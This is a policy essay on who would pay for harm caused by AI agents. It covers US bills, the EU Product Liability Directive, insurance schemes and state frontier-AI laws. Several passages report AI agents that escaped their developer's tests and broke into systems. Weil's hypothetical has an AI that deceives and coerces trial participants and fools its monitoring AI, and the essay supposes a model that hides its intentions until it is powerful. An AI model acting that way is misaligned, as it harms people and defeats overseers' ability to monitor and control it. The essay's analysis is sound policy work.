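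Whether an operator would pay depends largely on whose recklessness counts. Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, and the law does not recognise an AI agent as having a mind. In an article previewing the bill, Hawley wrote about users who deploy agents recklessly. A court would probably look at what the business knew when it deployed the agent.

The patients' claim for money under the new law is less certain. The existing hacking law lets a person sue for "damage or loss", but defines those words mainly as impaired computers and the cost of repairing them. That definition fits the hospital's claim better than an injured patient's. The existing law also bars private claims over negligent software design, so the bill's civil remedy against developers would have to overcome that bar.

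### Strict liability for catastrophes

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has written a bill on liability. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would make a frontier developer strictly liable for catastrophic harm that its model causes, so the claimant would not have to prove negligence or a defect.

Harm counts as catastrophic if it includes at least 100 deaths, at least 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. These totals apply to a single event or any 12-month period. The bill covers general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train and are powerful enough to cause harm on this scale.

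Only frontier developers would pay under this rule. Deployers, users, universities and several other groups would be exempt, and a developer could not use a contract to make them cover its losses. If more than one frontier developer contributed to a model, a victim could recover the full amount from any one of them, and the developers would then divide it in proportion to their contributions to the harm. A developer that releases a model's weights, the trained parameters that let others run and modify it, would be liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes caused by modified versions. Victims could sue individually or as a group within six years of discovering their injuries, and attorneys general could seek civil penalties.

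A developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model acted on its own or unexpectedly, but it could still dispute causation. If a terrorist used a model's advice to make a biological weapon, the developer might argue that the terrorist would have found the same information elsewhere. The victims would then need evidence of what the model contributed, and the developer might hold most of that evidence.

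The institute compares frontier AI to blasting and toxic chemicals, which can injure bystanders even when a company is careful. It argues that victims cannot prove carelessness when only the developer has access to the evidence. The comparison is disputable because people use these models millions of times a day without hurting anyone, and most uses have nothing to do with hazardous work. The institute responds to this objection by applying strict liability only to catastrophes. Strict liability would cover an event that kills 100 people, but if 99 died, their families might have to rely on today's law. Adding up harm over 12 months reduces this difference but does not remove it. Families below the threshold would lose nothing, because the bill would keep existing negligence and product claims in place.

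### New Jersey's chatbot bill and the CLAIM Act

New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607 would apply a similar rule to much smaller injuries, but only injuries to users. It would make a chatbot a product under state law, and its provider "liable for any injury to a user from the use of its chatbot". A user would have to prove that the chatbot caused them an injury. The provider would then be liable even if it had taken all reasonable care or had no contract with the user. Landes, in *New Jersey Wants to Make AI Companies Pay $5,000 for Every Violation*, infers from this that a developer might be liable when people use its chatbot through another company's platform.

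The $5,000 in that headline is separate from compensation for injury. The attorney general could seek a civil penalty of $5,000 for each violation of the bill. Users could claim $5,000 or their actual losses, whichever is greater, for violations of its privacy rules. Scott Christie, a lawyer whom Landes cites, estimates that a single suit could be worth hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars. Providers would also have to store conversations, generally for no more than two years, and assess risks every month. Both requirements would give claimants better evidence than they often have now.

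The bill's strict liability covers injuries "to a user", so it would not help someone whom a user harms. If the Soelberg killings had happened in New Jersey under this law, strict liability would have been available to Soelberg's estate but not to his mother's.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, has drafted the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would also clarify developers' liability for harm caused by their agents. Trahan released it as a draft on 7 October 2026, as *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) also reports, so the proof it requires and the defences it leaves to developers could change before she introduces a bill. Democrats will control the House from January, which improves her chances of getting a hearing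 there.

### The European Union's new product law

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, including AI systems that customers reach over the internet. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. Member states have to write the directive into their national laws, and it applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

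Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers how people could foreseeably use the product, whether it can keep learning after release, how it affects other connected products, and whether it meets cybersecurity requirements. A maker can be liable even if it was careful, and the claimant does not have to propose a better design. Both the business that built the agent and the developer that supplied its model could be liable, because the directive covers the makers of finished products and of defective components.

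The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but the directive makes this easier. Once the claimant has shown that the claim is plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if the maker does not comply, if the product broke safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use. It must presume causation if the claimant has proved a defect and the damage is of a kind that such a defect usually causes.

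Another presumption, especially relevant to AI, applies when a claimant still faces excessive difficulty proving a defect or causal link after disclosure, for example because the system is too complex to explain. Showing that the defect or link is likely can then be enough for the court to presume it. This could help claimants most in countries where courts ordinarily require near certainty. The maker can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

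A maker can avoid liability by showing that it never put the product on the market or into service or, in most countries, that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A developer can also avoid liability by showing that the flaw lay in the design of the business's agent rather than in the model. But if the model was defective too, someone else's contribution to the harm does not reduce what the developer owes the patients. The developer also cannot limit its liability to them by contract.

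The directive eases proof but covers a narrow list of losses. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, or the destruction of data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes and any data used professionally, and it does not cover purely financial loss, invasion of privacy or discrimination. The patients could claim for their injuries, but the hospital could not claim for its servers or lost income. The European Commission withdrew the AI Liability Directive, a separate proposal that would have eased some fault-based claims, so claims for the excluded losses depend on each country's other laws.

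### How a safe harbour moves the cost

The proposals discussed so far would give injured people a new legal claim or make an existing one easier to win. A safe harbour would take a claim away, leaving another defendant or the injured person to bear the loss.

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. It would shield developers from liability when "learned professionals", such as doctors and lawyers, make errors while using AI to serve their clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish information about how its model works and how it should behave, and give professionals clear documentation of the model's known limits and failures. The shield would override state law, except for claims based on fraud, knowing misrepresentation or use outside professional work, according to the bill's text on congress.wiki.

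Suppose a doctor uses an AI product to read a scan and it misses a tumour. If the developer had warned that the product often missed small tumours and the doctor ignored the warning, the patient could sue the doctor, whose insurer might pay. This makes some sense, because the doctor knows the patient and can check the scan. But if the doctor relied on the product reasonably, the doctor was not negligent and the developer is immune, so a seriously injured patient could have nobody to sue.

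The developer gets this protection by accurately disclosing its product's weaknesses, even if it doesn't fix them. The case for the bill therefore depends on whether professionals can understand the disclosures and act on them. An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would offer frontier developers a similar trade for catastrophic harm, where there may be no insured professional to pay instead.

### The hospital case under each rule

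The table assumes that the hospital is in the United States, except in the row on the European directive, and that the accident happens after each proposal has become law. Bills still pending when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

| Rule | Who would pay the patients | What they would have to prove | Status and text |
|---|---|---|---|
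| Negligence | The business, the developer or both | Duty, lack of reasonable care, injury and causation | Existing state law |
| Product liability | The developer, the business or both | That the agent or model is a product, and that a defect in it caused the injuries | Existing state law; its use for AI is unsettled |
| AI LEAD Act | The developer, or the business if it misused the system | A defect, missing warning or broken warranty that caused the injuries | Senate bill, September 2025; full text public |
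| Future of Life Institute's bill | The developer, if the harm counts as catastrophic | That the model caused the harm, and that the harm meets a threshold | Model bill, July 2026, with no legal force; full text public |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Possibly the developer, the business or both, though the hospital has a clearer claim | For the developer, reason to know of the hacking ability and a lack of reasonable safeguards; for the business, knowingly running an agent that recklessly caused damage | Senate bill, October 2026; Congress publishes the text of introduced bills |
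| CLAIM Act | The developer, more easily than now | Depends on the final wording | Draft, October 2026; no official text until she introduces it |
| New Jersey A5607 | Nobody under its strict liability rule, because the patients were not users | Not applicable | Passed one Assembly committee on 19 October 2026 and went to another; full text public |
| EU Product Liability Directive | The developer, the business or both | Injury, defect and causation, with help from presumptions | In force; applies from 9 December 2026; full text public |
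| RISE Act | The same companies as under existing law, since network maintenance is probably outside the shield | The same as under existing law | Senate bill, June 2025; full text public |

Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, the patients' claim depends on whether a few hours without computers at one hospital is a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The United States government classes health care as critical infrastructure, but the developer could argue that one hospital is too small to count. The patients would have a much stronger case if the agent had shut down every hospital in a city. They would not need to prove anything about the developer's precautions. The business that ran the agent would owe nothing under this rule, but the patients could still sue it for negligence.

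The outcome would also change if the agent had escaped from the developer's own tests, as OpenAI's did. Under the AI Agent Accountability Act, the company would be both developer and operator, and prosecutors could try to meet the legal test for either role. The European directive, which would protect strangers injured by the model after its release, could be less useful here because the developer might show that it had never put the model on the market or into service.

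Even a clear right to compensation is worth little if the developer cannot pay. Keith reports that speakers at the Washington panel discussed compulsory insurance based on the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on compensation for nuclear accidents. It requires reactor operators to carry insurance, and to contribute to a shared fund if an accident at any one plant exceeds that plant's cover. A similar scheme for AI would spread the cost of a catastrophe among developers, including those that had not caused it.

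## Would liability make developers more careful?

A developer that expects to pay for the harm its systems cause has a financial reason to prevent it. The strength of that reason depends on how likely the company is to have to pay and how much money it has. Economists have a simple model of this that applies to chemical plants as well as AI companies.

### The standard model of care

Let x be the amount of care a company takes, c(x) the cost of that care, p(x) the chance of an accident, and H the harm an accident would do. More care costs more and makes an accident less likely. Society does best when the company chooses the x that makes this total as small as possible:

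c(x) + p(x)H

At that point, one more dollar of care would prevent exactly one dollar of expected harm. Learned Hand's test for negligence likewise compares the cost of a single precaution with the expected harm it would prevent.

A strictly liable company minimises a different total. Let q be the chance that it is made to pay after an accident, and A the value of everything it could pay with. The company minimises

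c(x) + q · p(x) · min(H, A)

where min(H, A) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. If q is 1 and A is at least as large as H, the two totals are identical, and the company takes the right amount of care out of self-interest. If q is lower, it takes too little. Suppose the injuries in the hospital case came to $40 million, but the patients had only one chance in four of winning. The developer would treat the accident as a $10 million loss and turn down precautions that were worth buying at $40 million.

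Having too few assets to pay for the harm has the same effect, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. In an invented example, a catastrophe would cause $1 trillion of harm, the developer has $100 billion, and the victims are certain to win, so q is 1. A safety measure that costs $2 billion a year would cut the yearly risk from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. This would reduce the expected harm to society by $5 billion a year (0.5 per cent of $1 trillion). But the developer can lose only $100 billion, so the measure would reduce its own expected losses by only $0.5 billion a year, and it does not buy it. The measure would pay for itself only if the developer had at least $400 billion to lose.

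Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked which developers could pay a claim of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could. Smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere would probably go bankrupt, and OpenAI would depend on its investors' willingness to put in more money. OpenAI has grown a great deal since then, and Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in September 2026 that it was seeking funds at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. But OpenAI could not pay victims that amount, because much of the valuation consists of expected profits, which a catastrophe could wipe out, and of the skills of employees, who can leave.

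The model also assumes that the company knows p(x). A founder who thinks a catastrophe is almost impossible will spend little on preventing it, however large the damages, and Trout notes that founders of technology companies tend to be overconfident. Competition also distorts the decision. A developer that delays a model for six months may lose customers to a rival, and it counts those lost sales as a cost of care, although for society most of the money has only moved to another company.

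If courts knew the right level of x, a negligence rule could produce the same care as strict liability, because a company that reached that level would owe nothing. For frontier models, nobody knows the right level. Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that negligence only pushes companies to adopt established safety practices, whereas strict liability also rewards them for finding better ones. That is a good argument for strict liability where the developer can pay, but it doesn't address the $900 billion that the developer in the example cannot pay.

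### Damages for warning accidents

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, proposes a way to hold developers liable for catastrophic damage that no company could pay for. When an AI system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk. The developer would then pay before a catastrophe happened, since afterward there might be no company to sue or no court to hear the case.

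Weil illustrates this with an AI system that runs a clinical trial. It has trouble recruiting, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and fools a second AI system that monitors it. The drug injures 100 participants, who each suffer $100,000 of harm. A jury finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each injured participant receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

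Suppose the $2 billion safety measure in the example also cuts the yearly chance of a warning accident from 20 per cent to 10 per cent. Leaving aside the ordinary compensation for that accident, the measure would save the developer the following amounts each year.

| Punitive damages per warning accident | Saved on the catastrophe | Saved on warning accidents | Total | Is the measure worth $2 billion to the developer? |
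|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.5 billion | None | $0.5 billion | No |
| $15 billion | $0.5 billion | $1.5 billion | $2 billion | Just |
| $45 billion | $0.5 billion | $4.5 billion | $5 billion | Yes |

An award of $15 billion is enough for this particular measure, but making the developer value every measure as society does would take $45 billion. Without the measure, the harm that the developer could never pay for has an expected cost of $9 billion a year (1 per cent of $900 billion). A warning accident happens on average once in five years, so the award after each one has to cover five years of that expected cost.

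By the same reasoning, the $2 billion award in the clinical trial case may be too low. It covers the risk from one deployment, but if only one such deployment in five ended in a lawsuit, the award would have to be $10 billion to cover all five. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil describes spreading the expected harm over the cases that courts can compensate, which would require this adjustment.

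American law does not currently allow such awards. Punitive damages generally require malice or recklessness, which victims of an AI accident could seldom prove. Weil points out that state courts or legislatures could drop this requirement, but they have less freedom over the size of the award, because the US Supreme Court treats extreme punitive damages as a breach of due process. It said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be valid, and the award in Weil's illustration is 200 times the compensation. In 2007 the court also barred juries from punishing a defendant for harm to people outside the lawsuit, and almost all the victims of Weil's hypothetical catastrophe would be outside it. Some precedents support high multiples, as Weil says, but a developer would have a serious constitutional defence.

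### When the proposal would fail

The proposal depends on warning accidents being much more common than catastrophes. If the measure in the example cut the yearly chance of a warning accident from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, it would take an award of $300 billion, three times what the developer owns, to make the developer buy it. Weil accepts that his scheme works poorly if developers expect few warnings. Warnings could be rare if a system more capable than the one in his clinical trial story hid its intentions until it could do more damage.

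The break-ins of 2026 are evidence that warnings do occur. Biilmann (2026), in *Natural pacing through human accountability*, argues that accidents like these will slow AI development to a safe pace if courts and the public hold companies responsible for them. Biilmann, who runs the web company Netlify, compares AI with driverless cars. Waymo expanded only as fast as it could operate safely, while its competitor Cruise collapsed after one of its cars was involved in an accident with a pedestrian. But California's motor vehicle regulator suspended Cruise's permits after that accident, so the example also supports government oversight.

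Courts add punitive damages only to a successful claim, so Weil's scheme also depends on a victim of the warning accident suing. Hugging Face has not sued OpenAI, so the most widely discussed warning so far might have cost OpenAI nothing under the scheme. Under present law, an accident that reveals a great danger may do too little harm to be worth a lawsuit, but the prospect of a large punitive award would give more victims a reason to sue.

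Juries would also have to estimate the size of the risk. Weil expects each side to bring experts, and he argues on AXRP that juries can be imprecise as long as they are not biased in one direction, because companies respond to the average award they expect. He adds that any regulator deciding how strict to be has to make the same estimate, but without evidence from an accident.

Experts' estimates of the risk of catastrophe differ too widely for a jury to get a reliable figure by averaging them. If juries in the example put the yearly risk at 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the full award would be $4.5 billion instead of $45 billion, and the developer would not buy the measure. Awards that are too high would not make up for awards that are too low, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose one jury in ten awarded $450 billion and the rest awarded nothing. The average award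 would be $45 billion, which is the right figure, but the developer could pay only $100 billion when it lost. Its average payment would therefore be $10 billion, again too little to make it buy the measure.

A developer might also prevent the smaller warning accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. Facing an award of $15 billion, it could spend $200 million on a filter that halved the chance of a smaller accident. This would cut its expected damages by $1.5 billion a year, but the risk of catastrophe would stay at 1 per cent. Weil recognises this danger in an online discussion of the proposal. He would limit the damages to cases where the best ways of preventing the smaller accident would also have reduced the larger risk. This helps, but the jury would have to decide another difficult technical question.

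The overlap between the two kinds of precaution depends on the catastrophe. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, lists security against model theft, containment during tests, and monitoring of agents as measures that reduce both risks, and notes that weak containment contributed to the attack on Hugging Face. These measures would plausibly help against an agent that escapes and causes a disaster, but they would help less against a model that behaves well in every test and fails only when it has more power.

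### Compulsory insurance

Weil also wants the law to require developers to carry liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. A developer with $5 billion in assets has little reason to worry about the last $15 billion of damage from a $20 billion accident. If it has to insure the full amount, its annual premium reflects the whole risk, and the premium is lower if it can show the insurer that its systems are safe. Insurance also gives a say to people who may be more cautious than the founder. If no insurer would sell an affordable policy, and investors would not put up the money instead, the company could not deploy its model.

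Insurance can also make a company less careful, because someone else pays for its accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. To counter it, an insurer can inspect its customers, charge careless ones more, leave them to pay part of each loss, or refuse to cover them. American car insurers also paid for an institute that crash-tests cars. Insurance reduces harm overall if such efforts outweigh the moral hazard, and Trout collects cases where they did and cases where they did not.

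According to Trout, insurers put in the most effort when they have a few large corporate customers and could lose so much in one accident that they cannot safely wait to learn from claims. Both conditions could hold for frontier AI. He favours a compulsory scheme that covers only catastrophes, run by a specialised insurer that the developers might own jointly. He would not let a developer meet the requirement by insuring itself through a subsidiary, since no outsider would then have money at risk. Trout works for an AI underwriting company, which has an interest in such schemes, though he states that it did not fund the research.

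Insurers do less good when they compete for customers by underpricing risks, or when helping a customer avoid lawsuits is cheaper than helping it avoid accidents. They also deal badly with dangers they have not thought of. Before the 11 September 2001 attacks, American insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and afterwards they excluded terrorism or raised their prices sharply.

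Developers cannot buy enough insurance to cover the largest harms. Weil told AXRP that policies tend to stop at around $10 billion, and Trout says one company can get no more than $20 billion by combining several policies. If the developer in the example added $20 billion of cover to its $100 billion of assets, the safety measure would save it about $0.6 billion a year instead of $0.5 billion. Weil accepts in his 2026 article that premiums will not reflect extreme risks, because an insurer could not pay a multi-trillion-dollar claim either. He wants public oversight of those risks, and liability for insurers that publish false assessments of them.

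Compulsory insurance may also leave some of the people it is supposed to protect worse off. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that strict liability could raise the cost of insuring people against injury by more than the extra safety is worth to them. This objection is strongest where a developer passes its premiums on to users who already have health or accident insurance. It is weaker for people who have never used the product, because they do not pay the higher price.

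### What insurers sell to AI companies now

Insurers already cover many small losses from AI. According to Weil, Munich Re has insured AI models' performance since 2018, underwriters at Lloyd's of London back policies against chatbot errors, and some cyber insurers pay for security failures caused by AI. Trout found that brokers expected ordinary business policies to pay for most of the AI losses seen by late 2025, even though few of those policies mentioned AI. Insurers had noticed this, and a growing number were adding AI exclusions to their contracts.

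Insurers offer very little coverage for catastrophes. Existing policies almost always exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure, and they cap the payment for any single claim. This is because insurers have no long record of AI disasters to base prices on, and one disaster could cost more than an insurer owns.

In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, Reti and Weil (2026) propose raising money for AI disaster damage through catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors would put money into a fund and receive a high yearly payment from the developer. If a defined disaster happened, the fund would pay for the damage and the investors would lose their money. The developer's yearly payment would depend partly on an independent index of its safety practices, so safer companies would pay less.

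Reti and Weil assume that investors would expect to lose 2 per cent of their money a year and demand 10 to 14 per cent for taking the risk. Five developers paying about $10 million each could then support a fund of $350 million to $500 million, which might later grow to several billion. Even $500 million would be 0.05 per cent of the harm in the trillion-dollar example. Such a bond might give outsiders a useful price for the risk, but it would barely change how much a developer stands to lose.

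### The nuclear industry's capped scheme

The Price-Anderson Act requires the nuclear industry to carry insurance and pay into a shared fund, but it also limits what the industry can owe. Congress passed it in 1957, when electricity companies were unwilling to build reactors without affordable insurance. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), each site carries $500 million of private insurance. If damages exceed that, each of the country's 95 large commercial reactors pays up to about $158 million into the fund, or $166 million with a surcharge, so victims could receive up to about $16.3 billion in total. After a severe radioactive release, the operator gives up most of its legal defences, which makes claims easier to win.

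The industry owes nothing above the limit, and Congress would decide whether to pay victims more. No American accident has used up even the first layer. The largest total payment, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, was about $71 million. The Fukushima disaster in Japan, in which three reactors released radiation, did more than $90 billion of damage. For a similar accident in the United States, the industry would owe at most $47.8 billion.

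In the model of care, a legal cap on liability has the same effect as a small A. If a reactor accident caused $16 billion in damage, the operator would contribute its insurance and its share of the common fund, and other companies would pay nearly all the rest. The operator would still have a strong reason to be careful under any cap, because a meltdown would destroy its own reactor. An AI developer whose agent shut down a power grid would not have that reason, because it would still have its model.

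Supporters value Price-Anderson mainly because it guarantees that victims get some money quickly. Weil thinks this is the wrong goal for AI. He argues that regulators know how to make a reactor safe, so they can make up for the weaker incentive that a liability cap creates, whereas nobody can write rules that would make a highly capable AI system safe. He does favour the scheme's shared liability, which would make every frontier developer pay part of the damages from any catastrophe that one of them caused. This would make more money available and give each company a reason to worry about its rivals' precautions. A legislature could adopt shared liability without the cap.

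### Evidence from other industries

No study has measured how liability affects how careful frontier developers are. Evidence from other industries suggests that liability changes what companies do, though it doesn't always make people safer.

Oil and gas drilling is a clear example of the judgment-proof problem. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) studied a 2001 Texas rule that required drillers to insure against damage they could not pay for themselves. He compared small companies, which could have escaped large claims through bankruptcy, with large ones that could already pay. After the rule took effect, small drillers broke water protection rules noticeably less often, while large drillers showed no meaningful change, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). Some of the improvement came from small drillers with the worst environmental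 records leaving the market. Many small drillers also cut production.

This result applies best to AI startups. Google, like a large driller, could itself pay for any accident that private insurers could cover, so requiring it to carry $20 billion of insurance would probably change its behaviour little. Drilling is also an old industry, so insurers could base premiums on a company's safety record, but they have no comparable record for frontier models.

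In medicine, more liability has often meant more spending without better health. *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (Kessler and McClellan, 1996) compared elderly Americans with serious heart disease in states that had and had not limited malpractice suits. The limits reduced hospital spending by 5 to 9 per cent, with no substantial effect on deaths or complications. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) used a rule that stops active-duty soldiers from suing over treatment in military hospitals. Treatment that carried no threat of a lawsuit cost about 5 per cent less, and the patients did no worse. Doctors already have strong professional reasons not to injure their patients, so the threat of a suit may affect their behaviour less than it would an AI company's. But a developer could react similarly, by paying for tests that would help it defend a lawsuit but do little for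 safety.

Liability can drive companies to stop making a useful product, as some vaccine manufacturers did. The US Supreme Court recounted in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) that suits over the combined diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine rose from nine between 1978 and 1981 to more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of its three American manufacturers withdrew, and the third estimated that its possible liability was 200 times its yearly sales of the vaccine. In 1986 Congress created a fund that compensates injured people without proof of fault, and limited their right to sue. A vaccine protects many people who never pay the manufacturer, so a company that must pay for all the harm the vaccine causes but earns only part of the benefit may make too little of it. Weil accepts that AI may also benefit people who don't pay for it, but would reward developers for those benefits with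 grants or tax credits and still make them pay for harm.

Trout describes a 1981 study that used nuclear reactor premiums to work out the risk insurers must have assumed, which was about one case of serious core damage in 400 years of reactor operation. The government's estimate was one in 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. This shows that people with money at stake can estimate a rare risk better than officials. It doesn't show that the premiums made reactors safer, because strict regulation was in force at the same time.

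More direct evidence comes from cars. Trout cites a study of American drivers who agreed to let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount. They were already safer than average, and became about 30 per cent safer under monitoring. An insurer can learn a lot from braking and speed because cars crash often. An insurer of AI companies would have far fewer accidents to use in checking whether anything it observed predicted a catastrophe.

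Much of the research on whether liability makes products safer concerns harm to customers, and its findings are mixed. Customers who learn of a danger can buy something else, so companies have a reason to be careful even without lawsuits. Trout argues that liability and insurance should therefore matter more for accidents that injure strangers, such as the patients in the hospital case, who cannot punish the developer by switching to another product.

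### If nobody is left to sue

Some researchers fear that advanced AI could cause human extinction, after which no court could award damages. In the model, q falls to zero, and the developer has no financial reason to prevent the catastrophe, only its wish to survive. Weil replies on AXRP that a developer would still give too little weight to everyone else's lives, so his scheme charges for the risk earlier, after a warning accident. He wants legislatures to announce the rule in advance, because a company changes its conduct when it expects to pay, even before a court has awarded damages.

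The reply works in principle, but the loss from extinction would be so large that a tiny change in the jury's estimate of its probability would change the award by billions of dollars. American regulators value a life at around $10 million when they weigh the costs of a safety rule. At that value, the deaths of eight billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction would then justify an award of $80 billion, and a one-in-ten-million chance would justify $8 billion. It is hard to see what evidence a jury could use to choose between these estimates.

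A yearly charge would avoid the need for a warning accident. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government insure developers against disasters that private insurers cannot cover, and charge each developer according to its risk. In the invented example, the developer would buy the safety measure because it would cut the yearly fee for the uncovered $900 billion from $9 billion to $4.5 billion. The government would set the fee by surveying experts, including those at the companies. To encourage honesty, it would reward experts for giving answers that prove more common than the respondents predicted. This fee is closer to a tax than to liability, and setting it would still depend on experts having some idea of the risk.

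### Whether liability encourages secrecy

A developer that searches for dangerous behaviour and records what it finds may create evidence for people who later sue it. A company worried about damages could test less, keep fewer records, or route its findings through lawyers to keep them confidential. Trout cites research on cyber insurance which found that insurers hired lawyers who buried damaging information after a breach. This lowered the companies' liability but increased the risk of further harm.

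*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) replies that good records protect a careful developer, which can use them in a negligence case to show that it took reasonable precautions. The paper cites interviews in which judges, lawyers and insurers in the nuclear field confirmed that thorough records of how a company manages risk could reduce its liability and help it get insurance. The reply is convincing for a company whose records show that it acted on what it found, but a company that found a danger and released the model anyway would still be better off in court without them.

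Strict liability partly removes this problem, because victims do not have to prove carelessness and internal documents matter less. Weil's punitive damages would bring it back, because a jury would need to decide how large a risk the developer had run, and the best evidence might be the developer's own estimate. If an employee had written that a model had a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, that figure could be used to calculate a $45 billion award. Insurers could reduce the problem by charging more for a system they cannot examine, as Weil suggests. But a company can choose what to show its insurer, so this would work better if the law already required the company to run the tests and keep the results.

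## What would oversight before harm require?

Under liability alone, a developer decides what to test and what to record. Since 2025, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that specify some of this for large developers, and the European Union's AI Act specifies more. The three state laws share much of their wording. They cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and their heaviest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

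All three are mainly about catastrophic risk, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). They all define it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

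| Law | Who must comply | Main duties | Deadlines | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report on each new model; report critical incidents; protect whistleblowers | Incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger; summaries of internal risks every three months | $1 million per violation |
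| New York RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | As in California | As in California, but without whistleblower protection; large developers also register and pay for the state's oversight office | Incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Illinois SB 315, in force from 1 January 2027 | As in California | As in New York, plus whistleblower protection and a yearly independent audit | Incidents as in New York; audits from 1 January 2028 | As in New York |
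| California SB 813 and AB 1405, signed in September 2026 | AI auditors | Registration and independence rules; an optional state credential | Registration from 2029, though the governor has ordered faster work on both laws | None for a developer that goes without an audit |
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models, which the Commission has been able to enforce since August 2026 | Developers of general-purpose models on the European market; the Act presumes that those above 10²⁵ operations pose systemic risk | Documentation; for models with systemic risk, also testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports | Serious incidents "without undue delay" | 3 per cent of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

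### A published safety plan

A large developer in California has to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists ten topics the framework must cover, including how the company tests for dangerous abilities, protects its model weights and decides whether to release a model. The bill sets no minimum standard for any of them. A company could accept a high risk of catastrophe and stay within the law, as long as it described its approach and followed it.

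Anyone can read the framework, except for passages the company removes to protect trade secrets or security. Only the state's attorney general can sue for a penalty if the company doesn't follow it. A company also breaks the law if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless it did so in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

The developer can change its framework when it becomes inconvenient. If a new model exceeds the framework's limit on help with biological weapons, the developer could raise the limit, and the law gives it 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The model might be on sale before outsiders learn of the change. Preventing this requires a minimum standard that the developer does not write. The AI Act sets one in general terms by requiring developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, whatever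 their own policies say.

### Testing

The state laws leave testing to the developer. Its framework must describe how it uses third parties to assess risks, and the report it publishes with each new model must state how far outside evaluators took part. A developer can apparently comply by reporting that none did. Latham & Watkins calls third-party assessment a policy commitment that the company describes for itself. Outside testers therefore need the developer's agreement, and the developer normally decides how much access they get. If the results are bad, the developer has to do only what its framework says.

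The federal government also relies on developers' consent. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Under the AI Act, by contrast, the European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and fine a developer that refuses.

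Tests at the time of release come too late if a model does harm while still in internal use. SB 53 requires a public report only when a developer makes a model available to others, and the agents that entered the Medicare portal and attacked Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's own research and tests. The law partly makes up for this by requiring the developer's framework to cover risks from internal use. A large developer must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment it has made of those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the final text of the RAISE Act, requires the state to agree to any other schedule. Even so, a summary of the company's own assessment provides much less oversight than a test by someone else.

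### Independent audits

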